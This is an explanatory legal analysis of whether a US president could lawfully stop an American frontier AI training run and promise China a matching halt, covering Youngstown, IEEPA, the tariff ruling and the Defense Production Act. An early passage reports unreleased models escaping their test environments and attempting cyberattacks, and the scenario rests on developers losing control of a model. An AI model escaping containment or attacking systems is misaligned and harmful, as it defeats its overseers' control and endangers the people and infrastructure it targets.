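# Emergency powers and treaty authority for advanced AI in the United States

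## Who may act in an emergency and who may bind the country

Two bodies of American law would determine how the United States could halt or restrict advanced artificial intelligence in a crisis. The first, emergency powers law, covers powers that become available or broader once a president or another official finds that an emergency exists. The second governs who may commit the country to agreements with foreign governments. Both rest on the Constitution of 1787 and on statutes that Congress wrote mainly for wars, sanctions and trade.

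Suppose advisers tell a president that an American company's training run is dangerous. The company is building a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable of its time, and the advisers fear that its developers will lose control of it. China's government has offered to stop its own comparable run if the United States stops too. The president wants to order the company to stop tonight and to accept China's offer in the morning.

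The offer is invented, but much of its background is real. In September 2026, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). Goldstein and Salib doubt that Beijing would accept any deal that kept it permanently in second place. Later that month, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The Trump administration uses that term for all AI, not only for systems that exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither quoted passage commits anyone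 to stop anything. In November, Trump added that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) compares this remark with a Chinese record of the meeting, which gives little more detail.

The president's plan raises two separate legal questions: what authority the government has to stop the company, which is a private business using its own computers on American soil, and what authority it has to make the promise to China. A president could make the promise without having a lawful way to make the company comply, or could lawfully order the company to stop without taking on any obligation to China. A halt agreement, meaning an international agreement to stop or cap the development of more capable AI, needs an answer to both questions.

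### What the Constitution gives each branch

Article I gives Congress the power to make laws, regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, raise and spend money, declare war, and provide the army and navy that the president commands. Training a model for a national market is commerce on any modern reading, so Congress could restrict it by statute, within the limits of the Bill of Rights.

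Under Article II, the president holds "the executive Power", must see that the laws are faithfully executed, and is commander in chief. The president also conducts diplomacy by sending and receiving ambassadors and negotiating treaties. An Article II treaty then needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) recounts that George Washington went to the Senate chamber in August 1789 for advice on proposed treaties with the Southern Indians, and that observers reported he left vowing never to do it again in person. Presidents soon stopped asking the Senate for advice during negotiations. They now make most international commitments without a treaty, through executive agreements and non-binding instruments that the Constitution does not mention.

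The text of the Constitution does not give the president a general emergency power. This is unusual because, as the Cato Institute points out, nine in ten countries have constitutions that provide for a declared state of emergency. The few American emergency provisions belong to Congress, which may suspend habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) during rebellion or invasion and may provide for calling out the militia.

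Presidents therefore take almost all their emergency powers from statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how they declare, renew and end national emergencies, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets them block or regulate certain transactions with a foreign connection. McConnell (2026), in *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, counts about twenty national emergencies that Trump had declared by September 2026, in just over five years in office. Every president since George W. Bush has extended the emergency that Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), think that many of these powers have become near-blank checks. But a declaration only makes available the powers that some statute attaches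 to it, so if no statute covers a training run, declaring an emergency gives the president no added power over it.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on what a president may do without a statute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on a new contract. President Harry Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, but its report did not resolve it, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order cited the need for steel in weapons and in the atomic energy programme. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating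 managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and 13. On June 2, eight weeks after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

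Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court said that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure. Two laws did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act of 1950, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". That act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, is still among the first that lawyers consider for AI. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labour emergencies, and had voted against it. Black held that the president's constitutional command of the armed forces does not include the power to take private property to keep production going at home, and that the duty to execute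 the laws does not include the power to make them. Much like a statute, Truman's order set out a policy and rules of conduct for carrying it out.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, answered that Truman *was* executing the laws. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defence and military aid since the invasion of Korea, and those programmes could not go ahead without steel.

Several justices in the majority wrote separately, and the opinion that later courts have relied on most is Justice Robert Jackson's. Jackson thought that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and sorted the possibilities into three categories:

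- **Congress has authorised the act**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then "at its maximum", because it combines the president's own authority with everything that Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can rely only on independent constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have some authority. Events tend to decide such cases more than legal theory does, and Congress's inaction may invite the president to act.
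- **The act goes against Congress's will**, express or implied. Here the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last of these, because Congress had already passed statutes on seizing private property and Truman did not follow them. He also refused to recognise an unwritten emergency power. He wrote that the framers knew about emergencies and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He saw no practical need for such a power either, since Congress could pass emergency laws quickly and often had. In 1939 the attorney general had listed ninety-nine statutory grants of emergency or wartime power.

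### The training run in Jackson's categories

Truman took over the steel mills to keep them working, whereas a president who ordered a company to stop a training run would leave it in possession of its data centre and forbid one use of it. This difference weakens the argument of Justice William Douglas, who reasoned that a seizure obliges the government to pay the owner and that only Congress can raise the money. Black's argument still applies, because a presidential ban on training is a rule of conduct for a private business, and making such rules is legislation.

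The president's legal position is strongest when a statute authorises the order. Whether one does is a hard question, and most of the litigation would be about it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, reviewed the candidate statutes and concluded that existing law might achieve some of the goals of a federal system for tracking and licensing frontier models, but that a robust system would almost certainly require new legislation. Even if a court found that a statute authorised the order, the company could still argue that the order violated a constitutional right, which binds Congress as well as the president. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough computing power run the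 model.

If no statute authorizes or forbids the order, the president is in the twilight zone. Mark and Scher place American law close to this position: as of September 2025, they found no agency with authority to restrict frontier development before a model's release. The justices of 1952 disagreed about how much power a president has in this zone. Black's opinion leaves very little. Justice Tom Clark, who voted with the majority, believed that the Constitution gives presidents extensive authority in grave emergencies, and that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the extent of that authority depends on the gravity of the situation. Justice Harold Burton expressly left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Scholars still argue over whether Article II contains any inherent emergency power, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and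 Emergencies* notes the debate without taking a side. Much would depend on the evidence. A model that is already attacking power stations looks something like the case Burton left open, while a forecast that a model may become dangerous in three weeks looks much less like it, even if the forecast is right.

The Center for American Progress complained in 2026 that Trump had assumed control over the release of new frontier models without explicit statutory authority. If Congress leaves such a practice alone for long enough, a later president can cite its acquiescence as a kind of permission.

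The order is weakest legally if it conflicts with something Congress has done, even if Congress has not banned halting AI outright. Truman lost in part because he bypassed procedures that Congress had provided, and a president who gave the order because the Defense Production Act or IEEPA was too slow would repeat his mistake. The Court also counted the failed amendment of 1947 against Truman, but Congress had enacted a different way of handling strikes at the same time, so a bill that merely dies in committee would be weaker evidence of Congress's opposition. A president who asks Congress for power to halt training runs and loses the vote may be in a weaker legal position than one who never asked.

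### The president's claim to foreign affairs

The president's lawyers would want to treat the case as a foreign affairs matter rather than a domestic one, because the stop is half of a bargain with China. To do so, they would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936).

In May 1934, while Bolivia and Paraguay were at war over the Chaco region, Congress passed a resolution making it a crime to sell arms in the United States to either side if the president proclaimed a ban. He first had to find that a ban might help restore peace, consult other governments and secure their cooperation. Franklin Roosevelt issued the proclamation the same day. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to the president.

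The Court upheld the resolution. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress may leave the president more discretion when a law aims at a situation abroad than it perhaps could in domestic matters. He went further and argued that power over external affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the Union and did not depend on the Constitution's specific grants. He called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations, a role that required no act of Congress. Executive-branch lawyers have quoted that phrase ever since.

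The case is a weak precedent for the president acting alone, because Roosevelt acted under a statute. It is more useful to a Congress that wants to legislate. The 1934 resolution made private sales inside the United States illegal if the president made a required finding and foreign governments cooperated. A law on training runs could take much the same form.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited its own "sole organ" passage in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). In 2002 Congress entitled American citizens born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do this because the United States recognised no country's sovereignty over the city, and the parents of a boy born there that year sued. The government admitted that it was defying a statute, which put it at the lowest point of Jackson's scale, but it still won. Justice Anthony Kennedy's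 majority opinion held that only the president may recognise foreign states and governments, and that Congress cannot make a president contradict a recognition decision in an official document.

The government had asked for more, including "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers", and had cited *Curtiss-Wright* in support. Kennedy declined, writing that the passage from that 1936 case had not been necessary to its result and that Congress makes the law in foreign as in domestic matters. How much this changed is disputed. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* finds that the opinion as a whole suggests the old language still has influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) warns that the Court's reasoning could favour the executive in later disputes.

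The president starts from a much stronger position for the promise to China than for the order to the company. Only the president can negotiate, and he or she may talk to Beijing about a halt without asking permission. If Congress passed a law forbidding negotiation with China over limits on AI, executive-branch lawyers hold that the president could negotiate anyway and try to win Congress over afterwards, according to Just Security. The Supreme Court has never settled the point outside the recognition of foreign states. But how far the president can go in making a *binding* promise without the Senate or Congress depends on the promise's form.

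None of these powers extends to the company. Even recognition, the one power that *Zivotofsky* put beyond Congress's control, may be a "hollow act", Justice Kennedy wrote, unless an ambassador, eased trade restrictions and treaties follow, and those require the Senate or the whole Congress. In 1952, Truman's lawyers argued that because the president had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, he could seize the mills that supplied them. Justice Jackson called the idea "sinister and alarming" because it would let a president enlarge his power at home simply by making commitments abroad. A president would be making nearly the same argument if he promised Beijing a halt and then cited that promise as authority for imposing the halt on an American company.

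## Declaring a national emergency and controlling transactions

A promise to China gives the president no power over an American AI developer, so the president's lawyers would have to find that power in a statute. Some of the broadest statutes are available only in a national emergency. The president can easily declare an emergency, but it is much harder to use these statutes against an American developer.

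### From proclamation to renewal

The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets out a single procedure for using any statute that grants special powers during a national emergency. The president first proclaims the emergency, and must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The act does not define an emergency, and the president needs nobody's consent to declare one.

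Before anyone can use an emergency power, the president must also name the statute that supplies it, either in the proclamation itself or in a later executive order, which the president must likewise publish and send to Congress. A president could therefore declare an emergency and add further statutes a week later, but could not use emergency powers to stop a company and name the statute afterwards.

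The president and the agencies must keep an index of the significant orders and rules they issue under the emergency and send them promptly to Congress, in confidence where necessary. The president must also report the emergency's cost to Congress every six months. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends it to Congress. The act sets no limit on renewals, and the emergency President Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran is still in force. A president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by a joint resolution, which the president may veto.

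These rules only set the procedure, so the power to act has to come from the statute the president names. Bullock and colleagues report that presidents had relied solely or mainly on IEEPA in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the 1976 act by the time of their review.

### What IEEPA requires and permits

Until 1977, presidents controlled foreign property under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, both in war and in peacetime emergencies. Congress then limited that act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime emergencies.

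To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, economy or foreign policy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. According to the text published by OFAC, the Treasury Department's sanctions office, the president may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and any new threat needs a new declaration. An emergency declared over foreign hackers would not cover an AI model that had escaped its American developers' control.

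The president's powers, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, are broad and cover foreign exchange, bank transfers with a foreign interest and, above all, property. The president may investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit the acquisition, use, transfer, import or export of property, among other dealings. Justice Elena Kagan counted ninety-nine permitted actions by multiplying the nine verbs by the eleven kinds of dealing. The president can also demand sworn reports and business records, which would help the government find out who was renting computing power. Complying with an order discharges a company's conflicting obligations, so a cloud provider that cut off a foreign customer on the president's instructions would have a defence if the customer sued.

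The president's power to freeze property is broader than the power to confiscate it. Since 2001, a president has been able to confiscate foreign-owned property, but only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from those who took part in or helped with the hostilities or attack.

All ninety-nine actions concern property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". The person or property must also be under American jurisdiction. Congress set no minimum size for the foreign interest. A foreign customer's contract, a foreign bank's loan or a foreign fund's shares might each count, and a frontier AI company may have all three.

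Before acting, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance". Immediately after acting, the president must send Congress a report explaining, among other things, why the threat is extraordinary and why its source is foreign. For an order against an American developer, this explanation would be the hardest part of the report to write, and the company's lawyers would read it closely.

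The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 (Federal Register, 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Officials normally raise the dollar figure each year with inflation, but a government shutdown left them without the price data for October 2025, so the old figure still applies (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*). A large AI company could easily pay $377,700, so its executives would worry more about prosecution. Wilful violators face fines of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison, according to Treasury regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

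### The exemption for information

Congress exempted several subjects from IEEPA, including personal communications, most humanitarian donations and ordinary travel. The exemption that matters most for AI covers information. The provisions that created it are known as the Berman amendments, after Representative Howard Berman of California.

In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials". In 1994 it widened the exemption to "any information or informational materials", added compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds to the examples, and applied it "regardless of format or medium of transmission". A president may not regulate this trade, even indirectly.

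The exemption does not cover acts that the espionage laws forbid or certain exports that the government already controls for other reasons, such as preventing the spread of weapons. But IEEPA still defines those exports by citing two sections of an export statute that Congress repealed in 2018. A court would have to decide whether exports controlled under the replacement law also fall outside the exemption.

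### Emergencies over technology so far

No president appears to have declared a national emergency about AI itself. The Trump administration's list of AI orders, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, includes orders on frontier AI and security, state AI laws, and AI for science, but no emergency declaration. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the September 29 order that adopted the administration's name for all AI, Trump cited the Constitution and the laws in general but no emergency statute. Criticism of the June 2026 order on frontier models has been on other grounds, with Heath (2026) objecting in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

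Presidents have declared emergencies over subjects related to AI, and Joe Biden applied one of them to AI itself. In April 2015 Barack Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity directed from abroad and froze the property of people behind it. Biden used that emergency in a 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department proposed rules in January 2024. Bullock and colleagues observe that this part of the order attracted much less controversy than its use of the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but it still shows how far a president can stretch an old declaration, since Biden applied an emergency about hacking to AI training on the grounds that a trained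 model might be used for hacking.

In May 2019 Trump declared a second technology emergency, over communications equipment and services supplied by foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department relied on it in 2024 to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. In 2020 Trump had also tried to use it to restrict the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, but federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions. They found that the restrictions probably exceeded his authority under IEEPA because they regulated, at least indirectly, the exchange of informational materials.

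### The tariff ruling of February 2026

The Supreme Court's main statement on IEEPA came in a case about tariffs. Soon after returning to office in 2025, Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. Under the drug emergency, he imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. Under the trade emergency, he imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Two groups of small businesses sued, one joined by twelve states.

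On February 20, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court decided only what the statute lets a president do once an emergency exists, not whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies.

The government relied on the power to "regulate ... importation". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, accepted that to regulate something means to control it or subject it to rules, but said this does not ordinarily include taxing it. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. If "regulate" did include taxing, IEEPA would also authorise taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids. None of the verbs around "regulate" concerns raising money, and each describes something a president might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling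 domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way of controlling imports, and that a court had upheld Richard Nixon's 1971 tariffs under the same words shortly before Congress reused them in IEEPA. He also found it odd that, under the ruling, a president may block every import from China but may not impose even a one-dollar tariff on any of them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs from a ban in kind, not degree, because it raises revenue.

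That exchange helps a president who wants to restrict AI. An order that stops a transaction raises no revenue, so the Court's main argument does not apply to it. Roberts cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as actions IEEPA allows, and Kagan added quotas and quarantines, though the Court declined to define the full extent of the power over imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that Trump continued to rely on IEEPA to suspend the duty-free entry of small parcels, a suspension importers had already challenged in court. On August 26, he invoked IEEPA again for a new emergency over the electricity grid in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

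### The major questions doctrine in an emergency

Roberts had a second argument, which only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorisation from Congress before they accept a claim of sweeping executive power. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to reject Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency. Roberts thought that the tariffs were an even bigger matter, and that no earlier president had read IEEPA as allowing them in half a century.

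The government asked for two exceptions to the rule, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. Roberts refused both. He wrote that the Court had already rejected the emergency argument in the student-loan case, and he quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. He saw no reason to relax the rule for tariffs on foreign-affairs grounds, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he left open how the rule applies to other powers that affect foreign relations.

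The other six justices did not accept this reasoning, for different reasons:

- **Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson,** thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary reading of the text in context defeated the tariffs.
- **Kavanaugh, with Thomas and Alito,** thought that IEEPA authorised the tariffs clearly enough to satisfy the doctrine, and that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs in any case.

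Even the justices who agreed with Roberts disagreed about what the major questions doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, under which the president loses without a clear statement in the law. Barrett treats it as common sense about how Congress writes laws, and would still look for the most natural reading. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways.

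The outcome for an AI order would therefore depend largely on whether the justices saw it as foreign or domestic. If it concerned foreign companies, three justices would set the doctrine aside and three more would read the text without it. If it concerned an American company's work at home, Kavanaugh's exception would be hard to invoke, and six justices might demand a clear statement from Congress, since he, Thomas and Alito all joined the student-loan decision. The government could reply that stopping one training run is a small matter compared with worldwide tariffs. But the Court considers the full power a president claims as well as its first use, and a power to stop any AI training in the country would be very large.

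### Cutting off a foreign company's computing power

Suppose that a Chinese company is training a frontier model on processors it rents in a Virginia data centre, and the president orders the American cloud provider to end the service. IEEPA fits this order well. A foreign company directs the work, so the president can plausibly describe a threat with a foreign source. The Chinese company also has an interest in its contract and in the files on the machines. Presidents have used IEEPA in this way since 1979, prohibiting American businesses from dealing with named foreign ones.

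A court would probably uphold the order. The company might invoke the Berman amendments because its data crosses the border in both directions, and the TikTok rulings make that a serious argument. But renting out processors is a service with obvious uses beyond exchanging information, and the order would leave the company free to send its data elsewhere.

The president would still need a declared emergency that covers the threat. Obama's cyber emergency would be enough if the concern was that the model would help hackers, but the president should declare a new one if the concern was that its developers would lose control of it. Enforcing the restrictions might be harder than establishing the legal authority for them, because a foreign developer can rent computing power through a reseller or other intermediary. Rules proposed in 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify the identity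 of their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same.

### Keeping model weights in the country

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model's weights on the internet, and the president forbids it to make them available abroad. To show a threat from outside the country, the president could point to foreign governments or terrorists who would use the model. Foreign interest in the property is less certain. A sale to a foreign customer clearly involves a foreign interest. With a free release, however, the weights belong to the American company until someone downloads them, so the government would have to argue that foreign downloaders, or the company's foreign shareholders, have enough of an interest.

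The larger obstacle is the exemption for information, which Congress extended to any format. Because weights are numbers in a file, a company could argue that publishing them is no different from publishing a table of logarithms. The government would answer that weights are closer to a machine part than to a film or a news feed, because nobody reads them to learn anything and they serve only to make a computer do something. Bullock and colleagues make a similar point about weights when discussing the First Amendment, but they consider the scope of IEEPA's exemption unsettled. They think that if courts read it narrowly, a president could build a partial licensing system by requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling AI services abroad, and foreign developers to meet safety conditions before selling in the United States.

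The text favours the company because Congress chose the words "any information" and widened the exemption in 1994 to keep up with new technology. A judge who followed Gorsuch would not resolve a real doubt in the president's favour. A president with time to prepare would do better to place the weights under export controls first, because the exemption was written to leave that kind of restriction in place.

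### Stopping a training run at home

The most important order in the imagined crisis would be one to stop the training run, and IEEPA supports that order least. The danger originates in the United States, where an American company is training a model on its own computers and its American developers may lose control of it. The president could say that the real threat is Chinese competition, which drives companies to take risks, or Chinese spies, who might steal the finished model. Either argument might satisfy a court that was reluctant to second-guess a president on national security. But the president can use the powers only "to deal with" the declared threat, and stopping a run because the developers may lose control of the model is poorly suited to dealing with spies.

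The government would then need to identify a foreign interest in what it was stopping. Its boldest argument would be that a foreign fund's shares in the company, or a foreign bank's loan against its chips, is enough because the statute covers "any interest". On that reading, IEEPA would let a president run most large American businesses in an emergency, because most have some foreign shareholder. In February 2026 the Court described the statute more narrowly, as controlling domestic companies when they engage in *foreign* commerce. Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson both cited the 1977 Senate report, which describes a power over property transactions "where a foreign interest is involved". An order to stop computing in Texas would not be aimed mainly at such a transaction. The Berman amendments would hardly matter, because the company is neither importing nor exporting anything.

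The justices who sided with Trump on tariffs might not support a president who tried to halt domestic AI training. Thomas voted for the president because he regards foreign trade as a privilege that Congress may let a president control. In the same opinion, he wrote that Congress may not hand over its core power to make rules for private conduct inside the country, even explicitly. On that view, a statute that let a president halt domestic training at will could be unconstitutional.

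Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, reviewed the president's emergency powers and found no clear provision that would support a pause. He thought the Berman amendments would make it hard to shut down computer programs and that Congress would probably have to write new law. Bullock and colleagues are more optimistic and list IEEPA among the most promising existing authorities. The two disagree less than this suggests, because every use Bullock and colleagues propose for IEEPA involves a foreign customer, seller or buyer. Neither explains how IEEPA could stop a purely domestic training run.

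A president could still use IEEPA to make such runs harder. The most advanced AI chips come largely from Taiwan, and an order blocking their import would fall within the powers the Court left in place. Such an order would slow every American developer over the following months, including those that had done nothing dangerous, but would not affect a run already under way on installed chips.

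## Directing AI companies and communications networks for national defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require the president to find a foreign threat or a foreign interest in property, the requirements that make IEEPA so hard to use at home. The president can also use most of the act without declaring an emergency. But Congress wrote it to make American companies produce things, and the president in the imagined crisis wants to stop one from doing so.

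The original act had seven parts, called titles. Congress let four of them expire when it first renewed the act in 1953, including the one that allowed property to be requisitioned, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The seizure procedure that Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome in 1952 is therefore gone, and a president cannot use the act to confiscate a company's chips. The surviving parts are still numbered Titles I, III and VII.

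### The definition of national defence

The act's main powers depend on whether their use would promote "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces the changes. In 1950 the term meant military and atomic energy work. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The definition now covers:

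- "programs for military and energy production or construction";
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations;
- homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity";
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief statute;
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

Critical infrastructure includes physical and computer systems whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. An order to deal with a model that could shut down power stations easily fits this wording.

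An order based on a fear that developers will lose control of a model is harder to justify under the Defense Production Act. The Stafford Act covers accidental and man-caused events, but Mehra takes these to be events such as industrial accidents, sabotage and military attacks, and objects to presidents using the Defense Production Act against crises that have yet to emerge. A predicted loss of control over a model still in training would be such a crisis.

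### Priority orders and allocation

Title I lets the president give orders to companies in two ways. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other customers' work. Agencies do this by putting a rating on the contract. According to Bullock and colleagues' memo for the Institute for Law & AI, a contract rated "DO" takes priority over every unrated contract, and one rated "DX" takes priority over both. The act protects a company from damages if complying forces it to break another contract. A company that wilfully refuses faces only a $10,000 fine, though its executives could face a year in prison and the government can ask a court for an injunction.

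The other power is to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. "Facilities" covers almost every kind of building except farms, places of worship and private homes, so it includes data centres. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship" (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

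Six federal agencies now exercise these powers for the president. During the COVID-19 pandemic they used priority ratings to obtain masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients. Bullock and colleagues report that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended, perhaps partly because nobody is sure how far it extends.

### Money, information and voluntary agreements

Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Much of the recent money has gone to energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline to New York. An agency could attach safety conditions to payments for AI hardware, but a developer that did not want the money could ignore them. Congress must pass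 a law before the government can spend more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for a single industrial shortfall, and $50 million would give the government little influence over a frontier developer.

Title VII contains two powers that matter more for AI. One is section 705, which lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, and inspect their records and premises. The demand must help the government administer the act or assess an industry's capabilities.

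Section 708 allows competitors to make agreements that would otherwise expose them to antitrust suits, if the president approves. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of training runs. Section 708 may be the part of the act closest to what the leaders of several AI companies wanted when they called for slower development. But an agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign it, and the process is too slow for a decision needed the same night. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement that restricts competition less would not achieve the same purpose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government's agreement with medical suppliers took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared an emergency.

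### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has sometimes renewed it late. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions. It lapsed again in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

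The latest extension is shorter. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed a stopgap spending law on September 2. The law's text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends the production act until December 11, 2026. In early December the act is therefore still in force, but it will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again. The power to approve voluntary agreements is permanent, so companies could still make a lawful pause agreement after a lapse.

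Congress has been working on a longer renewal. In July the House narrowly passed a defence bill that would renew the act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. A separate bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would also extend the act to 2031 but would narrow Title I by letting the president use the priorities power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. For AI, that would usually mean declaring a national emergency first, which a president can do quickly.

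### The reporting duty of 2023

Joe Biden was the first president to use the act to regulate AI developers. His executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful general models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies had to report on their training runs, on who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and on the results of tests in which people tried to make the models behave dangerously. The order did not cite a specific section of the act, but its wording suggested that it relied on section 705.

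The department began requiring reports by late January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. No court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was lawful.

Opponents argued that the act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues consider both arguments legally dubious, because a duty to report does not by itself restrict anything and Section 705 does not require an emergency. They find the section's history a stronger objection. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. In 1992, George H. W. Bush said that using the section to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the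 lives of business owners and workers.

Mehra thinks Biden exceeded the statute. The order cited fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs among its concerns, and Mehra sees no link between these and the act's purpose of securing supplies for defence. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a plan the Trump administration was weighing in May 2026 to review frontier models before release. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act, and find no clear basis in it for making a company hand over a model.

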